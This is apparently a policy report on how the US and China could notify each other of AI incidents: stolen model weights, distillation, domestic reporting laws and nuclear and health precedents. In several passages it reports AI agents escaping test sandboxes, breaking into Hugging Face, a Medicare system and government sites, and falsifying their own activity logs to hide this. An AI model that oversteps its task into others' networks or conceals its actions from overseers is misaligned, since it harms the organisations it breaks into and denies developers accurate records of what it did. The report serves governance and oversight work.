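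Governments could try to treat the publication of a very capable model as an incident in itself, but would meet strong resistance. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to ban open weights, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Hugging Face's investigators had relied on an open-weight model that same month. China has embraced open weights too, so neither the US nor the Chinese government is likely to accept a definition of "incident" that covers a planned release.

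### The dispute over distillation

To distil a model, a company sends it a very large number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The new model gains some of the original's abilities at a fraction of the cost. Companies routinely distil their own models, or other companies' models with permission. American companies forbid rivals from distilling theirs.

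According to an analysis on Just Security, Microsoft researchers noticed people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data from OpenAI's models in 2024. On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI formally accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of such extraction in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026).

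The agencies say these companies made millions of requests to American models and hid the requests' origin by routing them through resellers known as "transfer stations". Moonshot allegedly used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. MiniMax allegedly tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool into responding as if it were a MiniMax product. The agencies judge that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

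*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that China called the accusation "groundless". The practice isn't limited to Chinese companies. Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

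For an incident channel, distillation differs from the theft of model weights in almost every important way, although some American commentators call both theft. Distillation takes months, so there is no emergency. The owner still has the only copy of its model. The suspected companies are also in the country that would receive the report.

The American response also depends on secrecy. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies advise developers to give suspected distillers subtly worse answers or switch them to a weaker model without telling them. No government would announce such a countermeasure to the country it targets.

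One argument for taking distillation more seriously as a safety matter is that a company could distil a dangerous ability from a closed model and publish the result, giving criminals the ability without the original safeguards. But the publication would be public, so a private warning would add nothing. Governments could discuss the problem in the regular dialogue. Lim and Kok report that George Chen of The Asia Group expects that later meetings could take up distillation.

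The dispute could still damage the channel. Bessent proposed the notification mechanism only twelve days after the agencies' accusation. If Washington sent Beijing a message about a "stolen model", Chinese officials might read it as a repeat of that accusation. The two governments could avoid this by defining leakage as the loss of the weights themselves.

### When a theft becomes reportable

A clause in California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report unauthorised access to its weights only if death or bodily injury results. Suppose a gang steals a model on 1 March and the developer finds out on 10 March. On 1 June, the gang uses the model to shut down a foreign hospital, and a patient dies. The clause would not require the developer to tell anyone during the twelve weeks between discovering the theft and the attack, when a warning would be most useful. Even in June, the developer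 might not know that its model was involved.

The EU's AI Act has much the same gap. Gomez and colleagues point out that its definition of a serious incident mostly requires harm to have happened. The EU's code of practice comes closer to closing the gap. It says companies should report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of weights and a model copying itself out of the company's systems, with a first report due within five days.

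However, the code is voluntary, and it explains how to report "serious incidents", which the Act defines by the harm they cause. A company could argue that a theft that hasn't yet harmed anyone doesn't qualify. Even if the company did report it, the report would go to European regulators, and the code gives no other government a right to hear about it.

Gomez and colleagues would escalate as soon as weights leave the developer's control. This is the right approach for a warning system, but they don't say how capable the model must be. Read literally, their criterion would require governments to warn each other even about the half-trained models at Fireworks.

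Karson and Koh of IAPS limit their example to frontier model weights that non-state actors have stolen and that "proliferate uncontrollably across global networks". That is narrow enough to avoid trivial alerts, but the best time for a warning is before copies are spreading everywhere.

A workable trigger could require an alert when a developer has probably lost the weights of a model more dangerous than any published one, whether or not anyone has used the leaked copy. Probable loss would be enough because confirmation can be slow. In the Fireworks case, investigators took a month to establish what the intruders had reached. The two governments would also need to agree on a test for whether a model is more dangerous, and they have only begun to talk about comparing how they test models.

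### What a leakage notice could contain

No government has published a form for notifying other states of a leaked model. Karson and Koh suggest drawing on three existing schemes for describing AI incidents: the OECD's reporting framework, the AI Incident Database, and a framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. All three are mainly about harm, so a report of a theft that has not yet hurt anyone would leave many fields empty.

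If a gang copied an unreleased American model that is unusually good at breaking into computers, a notice to Beijing could cover six points.

1. Which model it is. The sender would give the developer, the version and the date of the loss, and say whether the thieves got all the files. It would also help to say what hardware the model needs. If it runs only on a large cluster of advanced chips, few gangs can use it and investigators have fewer places to look.
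2. What the model can do. The recipient needs to know which attacks to prepare for, such as finding unknown flaws in common office software without human help. It doesn't need the full test results.
3. Which safeguards are gone. On its owner's servers, a model sits behind identity checks, filters, monitoring and an off switch. A thief who takes only the weights leaves all of these behind. The model's trained habit of refusing harmful requests does come with the weights, but whoever holds them can train it away.
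4. How to recognise a copy. A digital fingerprint of the files identifies an exact copy, but changing even one number defeats it. A watermark in the weights may survive some changes. The developer may also know questions to which the model gives peculiar answers, which would let investigators identify it without seeing the files.
5. Who may have it. "A criminal group offered the files for sale on 4 March" is more useful than a theory about who is behind the group. If the sender doesn't know, it should say so.
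6. What help the sender wants. It might ask the other state to protect certain systems, to have its cloud companies look for the model, or to seize a particular server.

The fifth point conflicts with Karson and Koh's proposal to keep attribution off the channel. A sender could respect the spirit of their rule by reporting what it has observed and leaving out whom it suspects. But the recipient would probably ask, and an official not allowed to answer might seem to be hiding something.

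The fourth point is the most delicate because a thief who gets hold of the watermark or the test questions can try to remove the mark or train the model to answer differently. Mistral's watermark shows that a developer can mark its copies in advance, but the sender might do better to keep both secret and offer to check suspicious samples itself.

### Would both states gain from a warning?

The argument for sending such notices is that both governments fear what criminals or terrorists could do with a powerful model, so both gain if each warns the other about a theft. Some of the argument's premises are stronger than others.

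Both governments plausibly have this fear. Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, argues that the United States and China share an interest in preventing AI-enabled attacks that could threaten their infrastructure or public safety. In the same collection, Qi Haotian describes preventing such harm as shared national security rather than a concession to a rival. Bessent's idea in May of a protocol on hackers and criminal groups is also consistent with a shared interest.

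Chan and Qi both take part in a dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua, so they are probably more open to cooperation than most officials. The two governments' policies are better evidence of official views. Both let companies publish capable models for anyone to download, so they evidently accept some risk from third parties holding such models. What they both fear must therefore be the leak of models well beyond the published ones. American companies currently have more of those, so Washington would probably send most of the notices and Beijing would receive them.

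It is less certain whether a warning would help. The closest precedent involves hacking tools that the US National Security Agency lost. The agency reportedly alerted Microsoft to the flaw that one of them exploited, and Microsoft released a fix in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool a month later. In May, hackers whom the American and British governments linked to North Korea used it in the WannaCry attack, which hit victims in about 150 countries, including British hospitals and Chinese universities. The warning protected everyone who had installed the fix, but many people had not installed it.

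A stolen model is harder to prepare for than a stolen tool. Microsoft could repair the one flaw that a stolen tool exploited, but no single fix would protect against a model that is very good at hacking. The developer would still have its own copy of the model, and could use it to search widely used software for flaws and report them to the software makers. This would protect both Chinese and American users, and would probably do more good than a general warning to be careful.

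The sender also has to benefit from giving notice, and one benefit is that the notice could later help it show that it wasn't behind an attack. Chan notes that attackers may deliberately disguise where an attack comes from. If the gang attacked China and made the attack look American, Washington could point to the notice of the leak it had sent a month earlier.

The sender has to weigh these gains against three dangers. One is that the recipient may want the files. If Washington told Beijing that a gang was selling the weights of the best American model, Chinese intelligence might try to buy them. Bucknall and colleagues list the risk of improving a rival's capabilities as a reason a leading state may refuse to cooperate.

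Washington could reduce this risk by saying what to defend against without revealing where the files are. But if the gang's server were in Shenzhen, only the Chinese authorities could seize it, and they could keep a copy of the model. Washington would then have to decide whether to leave the model with a criminal gang or risk the Chinese government obtaining it. Many American officials would find that decision hard because they regard China's progress in AI as a threat in itself.

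A notice also reveals that the developer's defences failed, and a rival may learn from its description of what the model can do how far ahead the best unreleased American models are. Bucknall and colleagues cite an encouraging precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States shared basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation with the Soviet Union. Both sides benefited, and the devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. Much of a leakage notice could meet the same standard, as long as the sender left out how the thieves got in. The exception would be a flaw in software that both countries rely on, because the recipient would need to repair it too.

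The most serious objection is that the state receiving the warning may be the thief. If China had stolen an American model, Beijing would learn from the notice only that the Americans had discovered the theft. If the notice explained how to recognise copies of the model, it would also help Beijing hide them. Karson and Koh therefore reserve the channel for thefts by third parties and leave thefts attributed to a state to other mechanisms.

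The rule is harder to apply to a theft than to a runaway agent, because the warning comes from the victim's government and only the thief knows for certain who did it. If Washington delayed its warning until it could rule out Beijing as the thief, it might wait for months while a gang used the model.

A short first notice would be a reasonable compromise. Washington could name the model, describe the danger and list the missing safeguards, but withhold how to recognise copies until it had a better idea of who was responsible. If Beijing turned out to have stolen the model, it would have learned little except that the Americans knew about the theft. Even that could damage an investigation if investigators were secretly watching the thieves, so Washington would sometimes have good reason to delay the short notice too.

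Leaving out state thefts creates another problem, because states also lose sensitive material, as the National Security Agency did. Suppose Chinese intelligence stole an American model and criminals then stole it from them. Beijing would be the only government that knew criminals had the model, and it could not warn anyone without admitting the original theft.

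## From the company to its own government

A government can't warn another state about an event that nobody has reported to it. For example, OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach in late August, but nothing on the public record shows that American officials did. If Australia had found the intruder then and asked Washington about it, Washington might have given the wrong answer in good faith.

Paul Triolo, the consultant who favours red lines, told the broadcaster VOA that the United States and China would each first need a domestic system that requires their major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Triolo thought the work would need dedicated technical staff, based in existing AI safety institutes or in new regulators.

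### Who reports, to whom and how fast

The table shows the main duties and promises as of early December 2026.

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Time limit | Penalty | Can the office tell a foreign government? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (applies from December 2027 or August 2028) | Providers of high-risk AI systems, to the national regulator where the incident happened | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Set by each member state | Yes, under a confidentiality arrangement |
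| EU AI Act and code of practice for general-purpose models | Developers of the most capable models, to the EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days under the code | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the Act | Yes, under a confidentiality arrangement |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if lives are at risk | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers | The law lists state bodies and the federal government, but no foreign ones |
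| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Frontier developers, to a new state office called DIGIT | 72 hours, or 24 in some cases | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Unclear |
| China, generative AI rules | Providers of AI services, to the "relevant authorities" | None in days or hours | Warnings, or suspension of the service | Not addressed |
| China, cybersecurity incident rules | Network operators, to the provincial internet regulator; operators of critical infrastructure, to their sector's regulator and the police | 4 hours; 1 hour for critical infrastructure | Fines under existing laws | Not addressed |
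| White House accord | Auditors and internal teams at six companies, to a committee of the company's own board | None for incidents | None | No government receives the reports |

The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI matter most for hacking agents. The AI Act legally requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for doing so. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, the code also calls for updates every four weeks until the company has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

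California's deadline is much longer than New York's, but the two may start at different moments. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" an incident, according to the copy published by the legal database Counsel Stack. New York's developers have 72 hours from "determining that an incident occurred", according to the governor's announcement, published by EIN Presswire as *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*. Under New York's wording, a company that spent three weeks deciding whether an event qualified could argue that it was still on time.

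The American penalties are small for the companies concerned. California's penalty applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), so the maximum for one violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The EU's maximum is at least fifteen times that share. A developer deciding whether to report an embarrassing break-in to California would probably worry more about its reputation than the fine.

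China has the shortest deadlines, but they come from rules that are not specifically about AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China's incident rules, in force since November 2025, mainly cover organisations whose own networks suffer an incident. If a Chinese company's agent broke into a foreign bank, the company could argue that the rules didn't apply because its own network was working normally. China's generative AI rules do apply to AI companies, but they are about illegal content. Article 14 requires providers to remove such content, correct the model and report the matter, and to report users who misuse the service. The Future of Life Institute notes that these requirements aren't directly tied to catastrophic or frontier risks.

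Most other countries have even weaker reporting rules. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, studied jurisdictions with no frontier developer of their own, including the EU. Only 22% of the relevant provisions they found were in binding law. Duties to report incidents mostly came from older regulation and applied to businesses that use AI systems, not the companies that build the models. A hospital in such a country might have to report an intrusion to its government, while the foreign company whose agent was responsible would not have to.

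### A break-in that California did not have to hear about

The Hugging Face break-in was the first prominent test of SB 53, and the law did not require OpenAI to report it. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The agents had hurt nobody, and an intrusion without injury does not meet the law's test for loss of control.

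The law has a separate clause for models that deceive their developers, and OpenAI's agents had falsified some of their own activity logs. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* notes that the law excludes safety evaluations, but this clause excludes only tests designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. A stricter regulator might have argued that the clause applied, though it would also have had to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

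Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the companies are obeying the law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The state keeps reports confidential, and its first annual summary, with the companies' names removed, is not due until 2027.

OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants the state to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This would cover what happened to Hugging Face. But monitoring would help the government only if the law also required developers to report what they found.

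Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies on 18 September to develop new safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). California's decisions will probably matter elsewhere. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on implementing SB 53, notes that New York and Illinois have already adopted similar frameworks, and that California still needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. New York's law shares some of SB 53's main definitions, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, so its faster deadline may not help with a break-in that falls outside them.

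### What companies promised the White House

These state laws matter because the federal government has no equivalent. According to CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, a Reuters explainer from September 2026, no federal system generally requires a company to disclose dangerous AI behaviour when it discovers it. Some older laws apply in particular cases. For instance, a publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. But that rule may not apply if an agent breaks into a foreign ministry without affecting the company's share price.

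On 29 September, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of protection:

- internal controls on what models can do, including controls to stop them from hacking into systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
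- an outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from the others

The reports therefore stay inside the company. None of the four layers includes a duty to tell the government about an incident, and Trump called the accord morally rather than legally binding. On 3 December, officials and the companies set a deadline of 31 December for the companies to form the internal teams and hire the auditors, and a target of 31 January 2027 for a first board review, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. None of the milestones Reuters listed concerns notifying officials.

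In October, the White House asked for more. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays an Axios story, reports that the White House's AI task force declared reporting and fixing incidents a national security duty, not a voluntary step. The task force did not say how it would check compliance or what would happen to companies that did not report. That month, three federal agencies also published practices for handling "control incidents", in which a highly capable agent breaches the limits on its task without anyone telling it to. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* notes that these practices are voluntary.

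A firmer federal rule may be coming. In November, the task force's vice chair, Emil Michael, reported progress on national standards for how developers report safety incidents, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The administration has not published the standards. If they created a single federal office to receive reports and set a short deadline for filing them, they would help the incident channel more than any of the state laws, because that office could speak directly to the officials who deal with Beijing.

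### From a state office to a foreign capital

Suppose a San Francisco company discovers that its AI agent has put patients at a Shanghai hospital in danger. California's SB 53 gives the company 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, which could be a local police department. If the incident counts under the law, the company also has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. That office may pass the report to the federal government, but it has no deadline for doing so and must first weigh the risks to trade secrets, the company's cybersecurity and national security. Federal officials could not decide whether to tell the Chinese government until they received the report.

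The report might not show whether the incident affects another country, which is what Beijing most needs to know. California's form must collect the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the model was in internal use, but the law doesn't require a question about effects on other countries. Adding one would be easy and would let an official pick out the few urgent reports without having to work out which countries are affected.

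New York's law is harder to interpret. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that the state's new office may send companies' risk assessments and tips from the public to other governmental authorities. That could include a foreign government, but a cautious official would probably send the material to Washington first.

The EU has the clearest permission to share information with other governments. Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed an arrangement to protect it. Such an arrangement would be much harder to reach with China than with Britain or Japan, because European officials would have to trust Chinese regulators with details of companies' security failures.

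China's system has fewer steps because its provincial internet regulators belong to a national hierarchy, so a report does not have to pass between levels of a federal system. The rules do not cover sharing with foreign governments, but Beijing could choose to warn them without changing the rules. The system is weaker at the first step, when the developer reports to the regulator, because no Chinese rule in the table clearly requires a developer to report an agent that has broken into a foreign network.

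### Borrowing from nuclear plants

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposed a federal system that would avoid many of these gaps. Ortega, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, divides it into three phases:

1. In the preparatory phase, a developer writes a "national security case" before it releases a frontier model. This is a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. An incident is any event that weakens one of the claims.
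2. In the rapid response phase, the developer must notify a government agency immediately, and no more than 24 hours after discovering the incident. The agency coordinates emergency containment if necessary.
3. In the phase called "hardening defences", the agency investigates, with access to the model and the company's documents. It can then order all the relevant developers to improve their security.

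Suppose a developer has claimed that its model can't help an ordinary programmer attack the power grid, then finds a user getting exactly that help. Under Ortega's rule, the developer must report this even if no outage follows, because the claim was wrong. Staff can check an event against a written list of claims faster than they can debate whether it "could plausibly" lead to serious harm. But this gives companies a reason to claim as little as possible. Ortega acknowledges this and suggests that the agency could review each case before the model's release.

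Companies and the agency would both name points of contact. A company could call a 24-hour phone line or send a standard form to an email address that staff monitor around the clock. The form would briefly cover what led to the incident, its effects and the company's response. Services Australia had neither arrangement when OpenAI emailed it about the Medicare breach.

Ortega justifies the deadline by comparing it with those in other dangerous industries. American nuclear plants must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within 1 to 24 hours of discovering an incident, depending on its severity, and then keep reporting as the situation develops. Laboratories must report an escaped organism within 24 hours, and airlines must report an accident immediately. The nuclear rules also cover failures that have hurt nobody. In 2024, a Connecticut plant reported that a backup barrier against radiation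 leaks had been out of action for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown.

The comparison is good evidence that companies can send a short report within a day. It is weaker on whether they will notice the incident in time. A nuclear plant has instruments on known pieces of equipment, and since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 at least two government inspectors have worked at every plant. AI companies have mostly found their agents' intrusions by searching old records. Suppose OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach on 12 August, the latest possible date, and that each rule had covered it. The reports to American authorities would have been due on these dates:

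- 13 August under Ortega's 24-hour rule
- 15 August under New York's 72-hour rule
- 27 August under California's 15-day rule

OpenAI wrote to Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in. Ortega's rule would have brought the news four weeks earlier, provided that Washington had passed it on at once. But 54 days had gone by before the reporting period began, and no reporting deadline would have shortened that delay. Ortega leaves open how hard companies should have to look for incidents, which may matter more than how many hours they have to report them.

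The proposal also covers only publicly released models. The agent in the Medicare case was internal, and OpenAI's Hugging Face test included a model not yet on sale. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write national security cases for internal use too. After the summer of 2026, an incident regime that left out internal use would miss some of the most important cases.

### How companies behave without a duty

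In its 2025 review, the Future of Life Institute found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Two of these companies had made narrower commitments. Anthropic promised to tell the US government when a model needed stronger protections than the company's second-lowest safety level required. Google DeepMind said it would "aim to" share information with governments if a model posed a serious, unmitigated risk to public safety. Both commitments are about what a model can do, so neither would clearly cover an agent that had already broken into someone's network.

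The most specific arrangement in the review came from Z.ai, a Chinese company. Z.ai told the institute that it had a 24-hour protocol for communicating with government agencies about particular dangers, such as biological or cyber risks, along with a duty roster and a named incident commander. The company reported this in a survey, so it shows what Z.ai says it has prepared rather than how it would behave.

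Four of the American companies had also agreed to share information with each other through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The agreement covers security flaws, threats to models and dangerous capabilities, but the institute could not find out how the companies use it. In principle, a rival company could hear about an incident before any government does.

Companies sometimes tell governments about incidents even when no law requires it. OpenAI said it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities about the Hugging Face break-in, according to KQED. UA.News reports that Anthropic told the State Department that a test model had submitted 19 visa applications through a public form in August and another in May. Outsiders often struggle to learn when these messages were sent. After Anthropic disclosed the Chinese espionage campaign in 2025, two senators had to write to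 the national cyber director to ask when the company had told the government, according to MeriTalk's *Senators Sound Alarm After First AI-Driven Cyberattack Hits 30 Targets*.

In other cases, outsiders alerted a government before the company did. On 28 September 2026, the research lab Transluce told the Canadian government that AI agents had tried to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada in May and June. Transluce could not confidently link the attempts to OpenAI but thought they resembled the behaviour of its agents, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). In the United States, OpenAI's agents tried and failed to hack an Education Department site, and used login details they had found online to retrieve public data from the Census Bureau. These episodes emerged during a wider investigation, and Mondaq's *The Attacker Is The AI Now* says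 they show gaps in OpenAI's ability to monitor its agents and promptly notify the organisations concerned.

This makes reports from outsiders valuable. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes a portal that accepts confidential reports from the public as well as from developers, and New York will also accept them. A lab like Transluce could report to either state, but it would see only the traces that agents leave in public places. It would usually lack the records needed to show whether anyone had ordered the activity.

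A company may also stay quiet because a report could be used against it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examined nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, treats enforcement, the anonymity of reporters and what happens after a report as separate design choices. The White House task force has discussed letting operators of critical infrastructure report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to Reuters. Extending that protection from the victims of attacks to AI developers would be more controversial, since it could shield a careless company, but a government that wants reports within hours may have to offer something in return.

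### Should the channel wait?

Triolo's order makes sense. If Washington promised to notify Beijing of serious incidents and then missed several because its companies hadn't reported them, Beijing might conclude that Washington was hiding them. A government should therefore be careful about what it promises if it can't rely on its own companies to report incidents.

But finishing the first step could take years. Almost all AI bills in Congress have stalled, according to Mondaq, and the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems. Agents are already breaking into foreign networks. The two governments could start with a smaller promise: when one asks about an intrusion, the other will question its leading developers that day and pass on what they say. There are few enough frontier developers for one official to call them all. The governments could also arrange for the victim and the developer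 to compare evidence, as Hugging Face and OpenAI did.

That promise would help only if the victim had noticed the intrusion, and Australia had not. In cases like the Medicare breach, nothing can replace a company searching its own records and being required to report what it finds.

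## The notification: when it is due, what it says and how fast

When a government learns that a company's AI agent is running uncontrolled in another country, it has to decide whether to warn that country, how soon, and what to say. Governments have faced similar decisions about nuclear weapons, reactors and epidemics, under treaties that required them to warn other countries.

### Accidents with nuclear weapons

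The United States and the Soviet Union signed the earliest of these treaties in September 1971. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war. They also had to send a warning if their missile warning systems detected unidentified objects or showed signs of interference, if this could create such a risk. The agreement has no rules on what either message must contain.

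It also required notice of planned missile launches, but only those that would leave the launching country's territory in the direction of the other country, as the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* (1988) explains. The 1988 agreement extended this to all launches of long-range strategic missiles and required the sender to give the planned date, launch area and impact area at least 24 hours ahead. This was easy to agree on because a state planning a launch already knows all these facts, whereas a state that has just had an accident may know very few of the facts about it.

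The 1971 agreement leaves it to the sender to judge whether an incident could create a risk of war. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged this to be a false alarm. It had been caused by sunlight reflecting off clouds. Moscow is not known to have told Washington, and the story came out only in the 1990s. Soviet officials could have argued that an alarm dismissed within minutes had created no risk. Telling Washington would also have meant admitting that sunlight on clouds could trigger their warning system. A government whose AI company has had an embarrassing near miss would be tempted to reason the same way.

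### Chernobyl and the 1986 convention

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The next day, Finland, Denmark and Sweden detected abnormal radiation. According to Bowdoin College, a worker arriving at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant about 900 miles from Chernobyl, set off a radiation alarm on 28 April, and tests showed that the dust on the worker's shoes had not come from any Scandinavian reactor. Swedish officials asked Moscow for an explanation and got none, according to Ukrinform's *Chornobyl*.

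That evening, Soviet television read out a four-sentence, 14-second statement that a reactor had been damaged and measures were under way, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *25 years ago* (2011). It gave neither the time of the accident nor its severity. Soviet officials had meanwhile asked West German and Swedish experts how to fight a graphite fire, and the experts probably learned more from that question than from the broadcast.

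The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) said it heard about the accident only on 29 April. According to the Los Angeles Times (1986), the head of the Soviet atomic energy committee replied that he had notified the agency as soon as he learned of it. Both statements could be true if the delay happened inside the Soviet government.

The IAEA's members adopted the *Convention on early notification of a nuclear accident* (1986) exactly five months after the Chernobyl accident. China signed it that day, and the United States is also a party. A state must give warning when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border and could affect safety in another state. The duty therefore begins before anyone abroad has been harmed. It also covers accidents at private companies under the state's jurisdiction, which would be essential in an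 agreement on AI.

The convention divides the warning into two parts:

- "Forthwith", the state must report what kind of accident happened, when and exactly where.
- "Promptly", it must add details that help others protect themselves, such as the cause, the quantity of the release, the weather, radiation readings and how it expects the release to behave.

The state only has to send the information it has at the time, and it can give an "assumed" cause if it has not established one. It must then send updates at suitable intervals and say when the emergency has ended or is likely to end. The convention sets no deadline in hours.

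No clear breach of the convention is publicly known, but in the autumn of 2017 monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium that no state had reported. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, probably to the Mayak nuclear complex, but Russia denied that Mayak was the source, and its neighbours spent weeks trying to work out what had happened. Even if Mayak was responsible, Russia could argue that the duty to notify never applied, because the levels in Europe were too low to threaten anyone's health.

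### Outbreaks of disease

The World Health Organization (WHO) has the most detailed rules. Under WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2005), a country must always report a case of smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, SARS or a new type of human influenza. For other diseases and for outbreaks of unknown cause, officials go through four questions:

1. Is the effect on public health serious?
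2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

Two yes answers are enough to require a notification. Under the guidance, the answer to the fourth question is yes if foreign officials or the international media have already requested information. The tests proposed for AI incidents include nothing similar. Adding it would be an easy way to account for how an event looks from abroad, because a worried inquiry from Beijing would itself count as a reason for Washington to send a notification.

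Countries must be able to assess an urgent report within 48 hours, and must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment, so a government can take up to three days. After notifying WHO, it must keep sending the information it has, such as laboratory results and the number of cases and deaths, and report any help it needs.

WHO can also ask a country about an outbreak it has heard of from someone else, and the country then has 24 hours to reply and share the information available. China missed this deadline at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. On 31 December 2019, WHO's office in China found a notice about "viral pneumonia" on the website of Wuhan's health commission, and WHO staff elsewhere saw a media report about the same cases, according to Medical Xpress' *Ten key moments in WHO's COVID-19 response* (2021). WHO asked China about the cases on 1 January and received information on 3 January.

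An independent panel later criticised the regulations themselves for their slow, step-by-step confidentiality and verification requirements, and wanted alert systems to work almost instantly, according to Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic*. Amendments adopted in 2024 name clusters of severe respiratory disease of unknown cause as events that officials must put through the four questions. The amended text has been current since September 2025, according to WHO, but the United States rejected the amendments.

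### What carries over to AI

Several features of these treaties would suit AI incidents. A warning can be due before any harm occurs, it can cover private companies, and it can go out while the cause is still a guess. The 1971 agreement is closest in purpose, because it was meant to stop one side from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. The other two treaties are mainly about helping people protect themselves. After a runaway agent gets into a foreign network, the message has to prevent that mistake and also help the people affected protect themselves.

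AI incidents differ from nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks most in how much outsiders can find out for themselves. Sweden had radiation detectors, and WHO could read a Wuhan website. A stolen model or a runaway agent may leave nothing that another state would notice, as the Medicare breach showed. A government that keeps quiet about an AI incident is therefore less likely to be caught than Moscow was in 1986, and the state it fails to warn may have no other way to learn of it.

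*Investigating the barriers and enablers to outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* explains that timely reporting depends on a country's capacity to detect an outbreak and its willingness to tell others. A treaty on AI incidents could make states more willing to report, but their capacity to detect incidents would depend on what companies find and report.

An AI incident can also develop much faster. Fallout from Chernobyl took about a day to reach Scandinavia, whereas fifteen real systems installed Claude Mythos 5's malicious package within about an hour. The health regulations give a government up to three days to notify others, which would be too long if an agent were still active.

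Finally, the sender may not be able to trust its own evidence. A reactor's instruments can break, but an AI agent can also falsify the records of what it did. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

### Notification or reporting

Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of IAPS propose three tiers for when and how Washington and Beijing would use their channel. The tiers draw on concepts from the Frontier Model Forum, whose slides for a workshop at the US standards agency NIST distinguish three activities. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) defines information sharing as a continuous exchange for learning and prevention. Incident reporting is a formal notification to a designated authority that a qualifying incident has happened.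 Incident response is dealing with that incident.

The hospital case shows how the three differ. Months before the accident, American officials might have shared information with their Chinese counterparts about how agents tend to escape from tests. On the day of the accident, they would notify Beijing that an agent was in the hospital's network. During the response, engineers on both sides could exchange technical facts while each country dealt with its own systems. Elmgren and Koh want the channel to carry only communication, so it would not commit either side to a joint operation.

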